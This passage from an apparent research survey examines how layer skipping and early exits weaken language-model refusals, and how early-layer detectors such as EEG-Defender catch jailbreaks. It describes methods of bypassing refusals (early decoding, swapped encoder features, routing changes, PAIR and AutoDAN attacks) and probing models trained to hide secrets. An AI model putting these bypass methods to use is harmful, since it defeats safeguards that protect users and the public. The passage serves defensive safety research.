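The first term penalises poor predictions of the training text. The second measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of the full-depth model, a comparison that FlexiDepth's loss lacked. The third is the average probability of running a layer.

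The comparison with the full-depth model did not preserve refusal. After Phase I alone, the model gave harmful answers to 46.80% of WildJailbreak requests, about the same share as FlexiDepth. Harmful requests are probably too rare in a general instruction dataset to affect the average much.

### Phase II: tracing a safe answer to a routing decision

A harmful answer does not reveal which of the thousands of routing decisions behind it should change. Phase II finds out by trial:

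1. Generate an answer with the current router. If it is harmful, start a search.
2. Change one layer's decisions for every token of the prompt and generate the whole answer again. Repeat for other layers, and note which changes make the answer safe.
3. Go back to the original route. At one of those layers, change the decision for a single token and generate the answer again. Repeat for other tokens.
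4. Record each single change that gives a safe, complete and coherent answer. If none does, try small combinations and record a successful one as a group.
5. Train the router to prefer the recorded changes, then generate new answers and search again.

Searching by layer first requires far fewer answers. A 100-token prompt involves 3,200 decisions in a 32-layer model, and testing each one would take 3,200 answers. Testing the 32 layers and then each token at two promising layers takes 232. The search tries both running layers that were skipped and skipping layers that were run. After each change, the router makes its later decisions again because the hidden states it takes as input have changed.

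The router gives each tested change $G$ a score $S(G)$, averaged over its members if $G$ is a group. For one request, let $q$ be the successful changes' share of the total weight when each change has weight $e^{S(G)}$:

$$q = \frac{\sum_{\text{successful}} e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{\text{tested}} e^{S(G)}}.$$

The loss is

$$L_{\text{II}} = \operatorname{mean}(-\log q) + \lambda_{\text{ctrl}} L_{\text{ctrl}},$$

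where the mean is over requests.

Suppose the search tested three changes with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and only the first made the answer safe. The first term is then 0.55, and it falls to 0.24 if the score of the successful change rises to 2. The control term preserves routes that already gave safe and useful answers, including answers to harmless requests, so that the router does not simply learn to refuse more.

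Phase II updates only the router, using the training portions of WildJailbreak and GSM8K. After training, the model answers requests without search or a safety judge. *Dr.LLM* (2025) had already trained layer routers for a frozen model on routes found by search, using about 4,000 examples, but it aimed to improve accuracy with less compute. Li and Harris apply a similar idea to safety, and their router chooses a route for each token.

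### Fewer harmful answers, but more than at full depth

The first five columns of the table give harmful-response rates and the last two give false-refusal rates, all as percentages. JailbreakBench is another collection of jailbreak attacks.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | JailbreakBench attacks | StrongREJECT | XSTest | WildJailbreak, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
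| Full depth | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 0.32 | 4.40 | 21.88 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 41.00 | 1.60 | 12.00 | 5.47 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 34.50 | 2.24 | 12.00 | 7.81 |
| SafeDepth | 30.21 | 5.72 | 25.25 | 21.00 | 0.92 | 4.00 | 8.59 |

SafeDepth's most convincing result is on human-written jailbreaks. If the sample was 1,600 prompts, as the percentages suggest, SafeDepth gave 404 harmful answers and FlexiDepth gave 887. Phase II did not train on this benchmark, so what the router learned carried over to other jailbreaks. SafeDepth also refused only 4.00% of XSTest's harmless questions, while FlexiDepth refused 12.00%, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything that sounded dangerous.

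The WildJailbreak result is weaker, even though Phase II training used that dataset. On 96 prompts, SafeDepth gave 29 harmful answers, one fewer than DiffSkip and 11 fewer than FlexiDepth. Even the difference from FlexiDepth could be due to chance.

SafeDepth remains much less safe than the model it was built from. Its harmful-response rate is more than three times the full-depth model's rate on WildJailbreak, nearly three times on the human-written jailbreaks and almost five times on the JailbreakBench attacks. These are all fixed sets of prompts, so an attacker who searched for wording that steers the router onto an unsafe path might succeed more often.

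The effect on other abilities was mixed. SafeDepth solved 66.64% of GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 65.66% for FlexiDepth and 70.36% at full depth. The gain over FlexiDepth is 13 problems out of 1,319, too few to mean much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SafeDepth scored 58.79%, compared with 65.52% for FlexiDepth and 66.95% at full depth. Guessing would score 25%, so SafeDepth lost about a fifth of the full model's advantage over guessing. One possible cause is that SafeDepth can skip early layers. Luo and colleagues confined skipping to the second half of the network because previous work and their own tests suggested that skipping earlier layers hurts performance.

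Two of SafeDepth's scores, 5.72% on HarmBench and 0.92% on StrongREJECT, are also hard to reconcile with the other models' scores. The other models' rates all correspond to whole numbers of prompts, out of 159 on HarmBench and 313 on StrongREJECT, but these two do not. They may be averages over several runs or come from different samples. The large differences on jailbreaks do not depend on these two scores.

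Li and Harris trained SafeDepth on only one model, with 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the method works on larger models or on models with different refusal training.

### What Phase II adds

Li and Harris removed parts of SafeDepth to measure their contributions. The first three columns are percentages, and computation is in trillions of matrix operations per request.

| Version | WildJailbreak harmful responses | XSTest false refusals | GSM8K accuracy | Computation | Seconds |
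|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without keys and values for skipped layers | 68.80 | 66.00 | 0.83 | 13.471 | 28.990 |
| Without adapters | 39.20 | 16.40 | 4.02 | 4.313 | 2.078 |
| Without Phase II | 46.80 | 15.20 | 67.78 | 3.816 | 3.412 |
| Complete SafeDepth | 30.21 | 4.00 | 66.64 | 4.001 | 3.565 |

The first two versions could barely do arithmetic, so their safety figures mostly reflect a broken model. The version without Phase II is the useful comparison because it was slightly better at maths than the complete system. Phase II lowered the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak by about 17 percentage points and cut false refusals on XSTest by almost three quarters, but it lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.14 points and raised computation by 4.8%.

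The WildJailbreak comparison is approximate because the incomplete versions' rates are consistent with a sample of 250 prompts, while the complete system's rate is consistent with a sample of 96. The intervals are roughly 41% to 53% without Phase II and 22% to 40% with it, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain. The XSTest evidence is firmer, as false refusals fell from 38 to 10 on what appear to be the same 250 questions.

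Removing all of Phase II does not show whether the search for individual decisions was necessary, because Phase II also gave the router its first training aimed at harmful requests. Ordinary training on refusals to the same requests might have achieved some or all of the improvement with much less computation. A comparison with a router trained that way would show whether the search was needed.

The routes suggest that SafeDepth's safer responses do not come simply from running more layers. In one of Li and Harris's examples, a user asks how a character in a crime novel could carry out a mass disappearance in Chicago. The full-depth model and FlexiDepth both gave a plan, while SafeDepth refused. When processing the word "crime", SafeDepth skipped layers 8, 17 and 28, all of which FlexiDepth ran. Li and Harris caution that such examples do not show which layers caused the refusal.

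### The cost of a whole answer

SafeDepth used more computation than the full-depth model on WildJailbreak, averaging 5.340 trillion matrix operations per request compared with 3.969 trillion. (The lower figure of 4.001 trillion in the ablation table comes from a separate run.) On GSM8K it used 29.7% less, 2.598 trillion compared with 3.697 trillion. The difference comes largely from the length of the answers.

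On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth used about 9% fewer operations per token than the full-depth model but 35% more in total, because its answers were longer. A full-depth pass takes about 15 billion matrix operations per token, two for each of this model's roughly 7.5 billion weights, so the full-depth total corresponds to about 265 tokens per request. The average full-depth answer had 123 tokens, which leaves about 140 for the prompt. SafeDepth's answers averaged 252 tokens, so it processed about 390 tokens per request, 48% more, at around 13.6 billion operations each.

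On GSM8K, the same estimate gives a saving of about 23% per token. SafeDepth's answers were also shorter, at 145 tokens compared with 167, so part of the total saving comes from generating fewer tokens, not from skipping layers.

A model that saves a fraction $s$ of the computation on each token uses less computation overall only if it processes fewer than $1/(1-s)$ times as many tokens as before. With a 9% saving, the limit is 1.10 times. A model that stops refusing will easily exceed this limit, because a refusal takes a sentence or two and a harmful answer may take a page. A developer who measured only the computation per token would miss both the increase in total computation and the change in behaviour that caused it.

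Harmful requests are a small share of ordinary traffic, so SafeDepth would probably still save computation overall. If all other requests were like GSM8K problems, jailbreaks would have to make up about 44% of traffic before the extra computation cancelled the saving.

Answers can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to refusal. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights were stored with fewer bits to make them faster. With 4-bit weights, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model took 292 seconds to complete a set of reasoning problems, compared with 285 seconds with the original 16-bit weights. The 4-bit version can generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but it wrote more reasoning before it answered. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that standard pruning often has a similar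 effect.

### From operations to seconds

Fewer operations do not guarantee a faster answer either. In *vSkipper*, Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) had FlexiDepth and the original Llama model generate exactly 256 tokens per request, so that answer length would not affect the comparison. FlexiDepth skipped a quarter of its layers on average but generated tokens 14.6% to 21.0% more slowly than the original. Running the router takes time, and requests processed together may need different layers.

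Their software, vSkipper, groups the tokens that need the same layer. With the server close to capacity, it brought FlexiDepth's average response time on GSM8K to 36.8% below the original model's, again with answer lengths held equal. In a single run, skipping layers only during prefill gave almost the whole gain, 35.6%. This is awkward for safety, because skipping during prefill also did most of the damage to FlexiDepth's refusals.

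vSkipper turns skipping on only when it is likely to save time, which depends partly on how busy the server is. The same harmful request might therefore get a refusal at a quiet hour and a harmful answer at a busy one. Da and colleagues tested quality on maths, reasoning and reading questions, which would not reveal such a change.

A simpler precaution is to forbid skipping where refusals begin. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs every layer for the prompt and the first two tokens of the answer, and lets its router skip layers only from the third token. The system was trained to work this way, so it may avoid the false refusals that appeared when Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's prefill after training. However, it saves no computation on the prompt, and the paper's main quality measures do not include refusal of harmful requests.

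## Harmful output from earlier layers in text and vision models

Layer-skipping models leave out parts of the network but still finish at the last layer. In two other experiments, researchers sent the output of an intermediate layer directly to a component that had previously received only a later layer's output. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, did this with text models, and Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, did it with models that also take images. Both groups reported that the models gave harmful answers to requests they otherwise refused.

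Harmful output from an earlier layer has two main explanations. The intermediate layer may hold a harmful answer that later layers normally suppress. Or the component that receives the layer's output may be getting inputs unlike any it had in training, which makes all its behaviour unreliable, including refusals. The difference matters to developers because training the model to work with the shortcut should fix the second problem, but in the first case the suppressed content would remain in the model, where other methods could expose it.

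### Taking the first token from an earlier layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly studied Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model with 40 layers. For early decoding, they generated the first token of the answer from an earlier layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, instead of the last layer's. They tried every second layer from 5 to 39. The full network then generated the rest of the answer.

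The requests came from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. The model refused these as written, so the researchers had another language model reword them to sound less suspicious, and kept 100 for testing. About a tenth of the reworded requests were harmless. The same language model then judged the answers, counting any that began to do what the user asked, or showed willingness to, as a response. "Sure, here is a plan" would therefore count even if nothing useful followed. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately on this, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the automatic judge lowered the score to 0.378.

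Decoding early at layer 25 gave the highest response rate of any single layer, 0.40, compared with 0.39 for the full-depth model. The rate rose to 0.55 when the researchers counted a request as answered if any tested layer after the 13th produced a response. Because this is higher than the rate at any one layer, they infer that different layers stop different requests.

The total counts 13 attempts at each request, though, while the full-depth figure counts one. Changing the first token can change the rest of an answer for reasons unrelated to a safeguard in a particular layer. A fairer comparison would take 13 answers from the full model, each starting with a different plausible token. The layers also often agreed with one another. If each had answered a random 20% of the requests, the 13 together would have answered about 95% of them.

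Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that early decoding can recover harmful information from most refusals, but the share in this test may be smaller. The full model answered 39 requests and gave no response to 61, while early decoding succeeded on 55. If those 55 include the 39 that the full model answered, early decoding added 16, or about a quarter of the 61.

A second test used the original AdvBench requests and took the first token from layers 1 to 5. It included only requests that the full model had refused (169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna 13B, another chat model). Human raters found more harmful answers than at full depth, especially from Vicuna, but also more uninformative text. Because every case started as a refusal, the rate of harmful responses could only rise, and even a random disturbance would have raised it.

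In both tests, only the first token came from the early layer. The full network generated any harmful details that followed, so those details need not have been present in the early layer. The method resembles the prefilling attack that Qi and colleagues studied. The results are stronger evidence that refusal depends on the first token than that early layers contain complete harmful answers.

### Leaving the image encoder early

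A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors called features, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32. With $e_L$ for the features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, $P$ for the projector, $e_T$ for the text and $\pi$ for the language model, the answer is

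$$y = \pi\big(P(e_L),\, e_T\big).$$

Bachu and colleagues replaced $e_L$ with $e_l$, the features from another encoder layer. The vectors have the same size, so the code still runs. But the projector learned to convert only the second-to-last layer's features, and the language model learned to answer and refuse with only those features as input. In one example, the image showed a television and the user asked for a website about making drug pipes. Given features from the fifth encoder layer, Llama 3.2 Vision described a photograph of a person holding a drug pipe.

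The tests paired harmful text with harmless images, such as a city skyline. One set combined 10 requests with 10 images, another combined AdvBench requests with everyday photographs, and a third used requests from the RedTeam-2K collection. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, checked the answers for harmful content. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's harmful-response rates and its accuracy on ordinary questions about images, as percentages averaged over groups of encoder layers. "After" means after the repair described below.

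| Encoder layers | 100 pairs, before | After | AdvBench, before | After | RedTeam-2K, before | After | Image questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38 | 45.15 | 83.33 | 67.89 | 53.79 | 18.40 | 24.80 | 24.85 |
| 9–16 | 70.00 | 47.50 | 53.53 | 37.78 | 49.33 | 9.57 | 47.25 | 46.52 |
| 17–24 | 48.50 | 21.25 | 51.20 | 21.60 | 48.62 | 3.53 | 74.14 | 73.32 |

Exits from the first eight layers answered only a quarter of the image questions correctly, so no developer would use them. The last group is the practical one, but its averages include the default layer, so they do not show how much an exit at layer 18, for example, adds to the rate of harmful output in ordinary use. That ordinary rate may not be low. On RedTeam-2K, the three groups differ by only about five percentage points.

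Human raters disagreed with Llama Guard about which layers produced the most harmful answers. Three volunteers labelled a sample of answers without knowing which layer had produced them. On the 100 pairs, they judged 29.54% of the early-layer answers harmful, 55.10% of the middle-layer answers and 66.00% of the late-layer answers, which reverses Llama Guard's order. On the AdvBench set, the figures were 39.70%, 83.33% and 64.38%. Part of the gap comes from broken or empty answers. Bachu and colleagues report that the early layers sometimes produced incoherent text, and that Llama Guard once flagged a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. Each volunteer labelled only 200 answers across all the settings, so these percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that very early exits mostly damaged the answers, and that the harmful answers someone could use came from the middle and late layers.

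Bachu and colleagues found that safety also varied across encoder layers in LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. In one case, LLaVA-NeXT refused to write a weapon-making tutorial when given its usual image features, but wrote one when given features from layer 10 or 11.

### Layer-wise Clip-PPO

The proposed repair trains the language model to refuse while it receives features from the exit layer. It adapts Clip-PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model answers a harmful request paired with a harmless image, and a separate reward model scores the answer. Training then minimises

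$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(-K\hat{A},\; -\operatorname{clip}(K,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big], \qquad K = \frac{\pi\big(y \mid P(e_l), e_T\big)}{\pi_{\text{old}}\big(y \mid P(e_l), e_T\big)}.$$

$K$ is the ratio of the answer's probability under the updated model to its probability before the update. $\hat{A}$, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The clip function limits $K$ to a narrow range so that no single update changes the model too much. For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and an answer has an advantage of 1. Raising its probability by 20% lowers the loss to −1.2, and raising it by 50% lowers it no further. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. The only difference from ordinary Clip-PPO is that $e_l$ replaces $e_L$.

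Bachu and colleagues froze the encoder and projector and trained small LoRA matrices in the language model on requests from RedTeam-2K. The rate of harmful output, as judged by Llama Guard, fell in every layer group on all three test sets. The average fell from 64.62% to 37.96% on the 100 pairs, from 62.68% to 42.42% on AdvBench and from 50.58% to 10.50% on RedTeam-2K. The RedTeam-2K result is the most favourable because its test requests come from the same collection as the training data. The other two sets may also partly overlap with the training data, since RedTeam-2K takes some of its requests from AdvBench. On the 100 pairs, the rate judged by human raters also fell, from 50.21% to 16.74%.

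Supervised fine-tuning on the same collection had a smaller effect. It lowered the average on the 100 pairs to 55.14%, but the middle layers only went from 70.00% to 69.00%.

The repaired models gave safer answers without refusing more harmless questions on average. Their average refusal rate on 150 harmless XSTest questions fell from 4.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy on image questions changed by no more than one percentage point. Some of the safer answers were still poor. One repaired model responded to a plain request for bomb-making instructions by apologising that it was "not sure what you're asking". Another, asked to design a website about making a gun, replied only that making one was possible.

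Each round of training covers one exit layer. A system that chose a different exit for each image would need a model that is safe at every exit, which Bachu and colleagues leave to future work. They also extend a standard theoretical result for this type of algorithm, that small enough updates can improve the expected reward. Their result applies to the chosen layer and depends on the reward model measuring harm accurately.

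The experiments do not test whether the same training with the default features would also reduce harmful answers at other exits, which it might do just by strengthening refusal in general. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement depends on training with the exit layer's features.

### Suppressed content or unfamiliar inputs

Later in their paper, Bachu and colleagues attribute the vision results to the model receiving combinations of image and text it never had in training. This explanation fits the experiment much better than suppression does. The image is harmless, and the harmful request still passes through every layer of the language model. Exiting the encoder early skips only some of the image processing, so it cannot remove a layer that was blocking a harmful answer. The paper's abstract refers instead to harmful information spread unevenly across the encoder, which fits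 the experiment much less well.

There is evidence that safety training leaves unwanted information in place in text models. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreaks to get three small chat models to give figures they usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They trained probes to predict those answers from the models' hidden states for a neutral sentence that only named the country. Some predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at above 0.8. Probes trained on the models before chat and safety training sometimes worked on the later versions too, which suggests that the training left this information largely where it was.

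These probes predict single numbers, which are a different kind of content from instructions for a crime. A probe can also succeed by picking up related facts, such as a country's wealth. The experiment shows that the information survives in the hidden states, but not that later layers keep it out of the answer.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They applied the output head to hidden states from a middle layer and gave the most likely words to a second model, which tried to guess the secret. On ordinary conversations, this usually improved the guesses. As a control, they did the same with the original models, which had no secret. This gave little or no help, so the method was picking up something specific to the secretive models.

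Reading the middle layers worked less well when the user asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret. A model may likewise recognise a harmful request by its topic and refuse without working out an answer, which would leave later layers with nothing to suppress. Forcing the opening words of the answer worked better than reading the middle layers, with success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret.

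Other work suggests that the later layers help to produce harmful answers as well as refusals. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content? (2026)* traced which parts of several models made harmful output more likely and found the strongest effects in the late layers. Its most detailed token-level analysis used only one pair of prompts, so those results are tentative. The experiments in *SafeDepth* suggest that the late layers may also turn a model's recognition of harm into a refusal. If so, a model that exits before that point could fail to refuse even if it had not yet formed a harmful answer.

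An intermediate state sent to the output head is also likely to be a poor match for it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that probes for harmful behaviour in a 36-layer Qwen model worked best at layer 22. It links this to earlier findings that middle layers represent abstract meaning, which later layers convert into words. A middle layer can therefore contain a clear signal about harm in a form that the output head handles badly. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that when models exited at very early layers, their text was of extremely low quality and they were often overconfident in wrong answers. For its 32-layer models, it allowed exits only from layer 16 onwards.

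The most direct test is to train the exits and see whether they still give harmful answers. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) used a method called Balcony to add exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each exit has one extra transformer layer, trained to match the full model's next-token probabilities on general text while the original weights stay frozen. They then attacked each exit and the full model separately, using 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks and an automated search for text that would make each one comply.

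| Attack success rate (%) | Exit 15 | Exit 18 | Exit 21 | Full depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdvBench | 2 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 36 | – | – | 44 |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 46 | – | – | 54 |

Llama 3 was harder to jailbreak at these exits than at full depth. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 2 of 50 requests at exit 15 (rough interval 1% to 13%) and 14 of 50 at full depth (17% to 42%). If the early layers held harmful answers that only the later layers blocked, the exits should have been easier to jailbreak. For Llama 2, the gap was only four requests on each benchmark, which could easily be chance.

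This favours the mismatch explanation, but a weak model may also fail to produce a harmful answer because it is bad at following any instruction. Llama 3's exit 15 scored 31.0% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Exits 18 and 21 matched the full model's 62.1% on that test but were clearly worse on several others. Najmuldeen and Mousavi link the low success rates at Llama 3's early exits to this lack of ability.

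It is also uncertain how much refusal training the models had. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call the original models safety-aligned in one place and simply pretrained in another, and they do not report how often the models refused without an attack. Without refusal training, the models would have had no refusals for an early exit to bypass.

Neither original experiment appears to have been directly replicated on newer models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and Balcony tests trained exits instead of the untrained shortcut that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used. For vision-language models, the nearest recent work is *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested a safety intervention at different layers of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, but without early exits. The intervention worked best in the middle layers, where the average attack success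 rate was 21.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and 11.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, though for Qwen2.5-VL the advantage over other layers was small.

A clearer test would compare trained and untrained exits at the same layers, with no attack, in a current chat model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests. If exits trained only on ordinary text refused as often as the full model while the untrained ones complied, mismatch would be the better explanation. If both complied but still answered harmless questions well, the more likely cause would be the loss of what the missing layers do.

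## EEG-Defender: detecting jailbreaks from early layers

An early hidden state that produces poor text can still be useful for classification. *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024), named for "early exit generation", uses a chat model's early layers to decide whether it should answer. If enough layers classify the prompt as harmful, the software returns a stock refusal before the model generates its first token. The method cut the average success rate of ten jailbreak attacks by about 85%, but later work casts doubt on how well such detectors handle unfamiliar prompts and attackers who know about the detector.

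### How the layers vote

Zhao and colleagues first compared 60 harmless prompts, 60 plainly harmful ones and 60 jailbreaks. At layer 6, the jailbreaks' hidden states were close to those of the harmful prompts. By the last layers, they had moved towards those of the harmless prompts. A detector that reads early layers might therefore catch jailbreaks that the full model answers.

They build and run the detector as follows:

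1. Take prompts with harmful or harmless labels, and keep only the harmful ones that the model already refuses. The prompts came from ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a public chatbot. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 302 of its 384 harmful training prompts, and Vicuna-7B refused 140.
2. Run each prompt and record the hidden state of its last token after every layer.
3. At each layer, average the harmful prompts' states to get a harmful reference point, and do the same for the harmless prompts.
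4. For a new prompt, compare its state with both reference points at each of the first 24 of the model's 32 layers. Each layer votes for the closer one.
5. Refuse if the number of harmful votes exceeds a threshold, which is 12 for Vicuna and 11 for Llama 2.

The distance between a state $e$ and a reference point $g$ depends only on their directions:

$$d(e,g) = 1 - \frac{e \cdot g}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

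For example, suppose the harmless reference point is (1, 0), the harmful one is (0, 1) and the prompt's state is (3, 4). The state's cosine distance is 0.4 from the harmless point and 0.2 from the harmful one, so the layer counts as a vote for "harmful".

On Vicuna, a refusal needs 13 votes that the prompt is harmful, so the software can stop no earlier than layer 13. A prompt that passes continues through the remaining layers. In one example, a jailbreak asking for a bot that spreads disinformation received 20 harmful votes. A request for a bot that spreads "inspiration and news", with a similar string of odd characters attached, received 7.

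### Results on ten attacks

Zhao and colleagues turned 50 harmful questions into 750 jailbreak prompts and measured false refusals on 300 harmless instructions. The table gives results for EEG-Defender and five other defences as percentages.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, Llama 2 | False refusals, Vicuna | False refusals, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3 | 27.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
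| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks unnatural | 79.3 | 20.5 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| ICD | Adds example refusals to the prompt | 62.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 51.7 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds instructions to be responsible | 59.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 40.0 |
| RA-LLM | Retries the prompt with parts removed | 26.3 | 21.8 | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| SafeDecoding | Makes refusal words more likely | 9.5 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| EEG-Defender | Counts votes from early layers | 8.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

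Of these defences, only EEG-Defender brought attack success below 10% on both models while refusing at most a fifth of harmless requests on each. It still raised false refusals on Vicuna from 13 to 33 out of 300. On a third model, Guanaco-7B, it lowered attack success from 67.7% to 10.0% and raised false refusals from 10.0% to 16.7%.

EEG-Defender is weaker against the PAIR attack than its averages suggest. It blocked every prompt from the AutoDAN attack on Vicuna and Llama 2, but PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request, still succeeded 30% of the time on Vicuna and 40% on Llama 2. A rewritten request may no longer resemble the plainly harmful prompts used to set the reference point.

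EEG-Defender's results also depend on the choice of reference prompts. When Zhao and colleagues included harmful prompts that Vicuna had answered, PAIR's success rate fell to 1%, but AutoDAN's rose from 0% to 61%. Overall attack success rose to 12.1% and false refusals to 15.3%.

The attack figures are approximate because Zhao and colleagues searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases and did not check whether the rest was harmful. The attackers did not design their prompts to evade EEG-Defender.

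The detector caught 96.1% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat's test set, compared with 39.6% for the guard model Llama Guard. But about four in ten of the prompts the detector flagged were harmless, and its reference points also came from ToxicChat, which gave it an advantage.

EEG-Defender adds very little computation. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.83% extra after subtracting the computation saved by not answering blocked prompts, but they did not time the system, and their formula gives a total for the original model more than 200 times the one they print. Counting the operations directly is more useful. Comparing a 4,096-entry state with two reference points at 24 layers takes about 0.4 million operations, while running one token through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 13 billion.

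### Why early classification can work when early generation fails

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, had found a similar early signal in models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's hidden state at each layer to separate malicious from normal prompts. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, about 80% after it and above 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models, which suggests that the distinction comes from pretraining.

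Zhou and colleagues applied the output head to intermediate states to see what later layers did. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, layers 16 to 24 produced words with a positive or negative tone, which later layers turned into the opening of an answer or a refusal. Base models did not show this pattern. With jailbreaks, the early classifiers still identified the prompt as harmful, but the tone in the middle layers became ambiguous.

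The EEG-Defender paper also measured how consistently malicious prompts produced the same likely words in those layers. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.81 and answered 1% of jailbreaks, while Vicuna-7B scored 0.25 and answered 65%. Across seven models, the correlation between consistency and jailbreak success was −0.81. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of consistency from other differences in training, but the result fits the cases in which SafeDepth's probes detected a harmful prompt that the model still answered.

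The baseline models in *LayerSkip* show that classification and generation can respond very differently to an early exit. Elhoushi and colleagues sent the middle layer's output straight to the output head, with no extra training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Llama 2 13B, last layer | Llama 2 13B, middle layer | Llama 3 8B, last layer | Llama 3 8B, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
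| MMLU (multiple choice) | 55.2 | 49.2 | 66.5 | 27.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (open-ended) | 31.5 | 0.6 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA (open-ended) | 66.2 | 4.4 | 65.5 | 0.0 |

Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast in Llama 2. A multiple-choice question has only four options, while an open-ended answer requires the model to choose each token from thousands. Errors also accumulate over an open-ended answer. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right has only a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

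Llama 3 is an exception, since its middle-layer MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. But a detector uses its own classifier, trained on states from the layer it reads, rather than the output head. Li and Harris's probe worked well at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the base model's output head was almost useless.

### Harmful intent or familiar topics

High accuracy in an early layer does not prove that the layer represents harm. Zhou and colleagues took their malicious prompts from safety benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones, so a classifier could have relied on differences in topic or style. They argue that the near-chance result before the first layer rules out overfitting, but a classifier that relied on topic would also fail there, because the last token's vector does not yet contain any information about the rest of the prompt.

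Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used a better control, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on related subjects. They trained probes at layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B. The layer-8 probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of only 0.643 but separated two collections of harmless prompts at 0.866, so it was apparently detecting topic or style more than harm. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless requests much better, at 0.933.

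Even the layer-16 probe's threshold did not carry over to new prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set it to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data were 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a modified version of EEG-Defender on Vicuna. It missed 82% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests and flagged 77% of harmless texts, although they had set the threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on their validation data. Their version averaged the distances across layers instead of counting votes. Its harmless reference prompts were mostly exam questions, and its harmful ones included jailbreaks, whereas the original's harmful prompts were all requests that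 the model had refused. Because of these changes, the result does not show how the original would have performed, but it does show that a detector of this type can fail badly when its reference prompts differ from the traffic it monitors.

### Combining layers at different depths

EEG-Defender gives 24 layers equal votes, although neighbouring layers contain much the same information. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues instead choose layers that complement one another. They train a classifier at every layer, test how each classifier responds to prompts disguised in various ways, and drop layers whose responses are too similar. Their detector, Sentinel, then classifies the combined hidden states of the remaining layers, which for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

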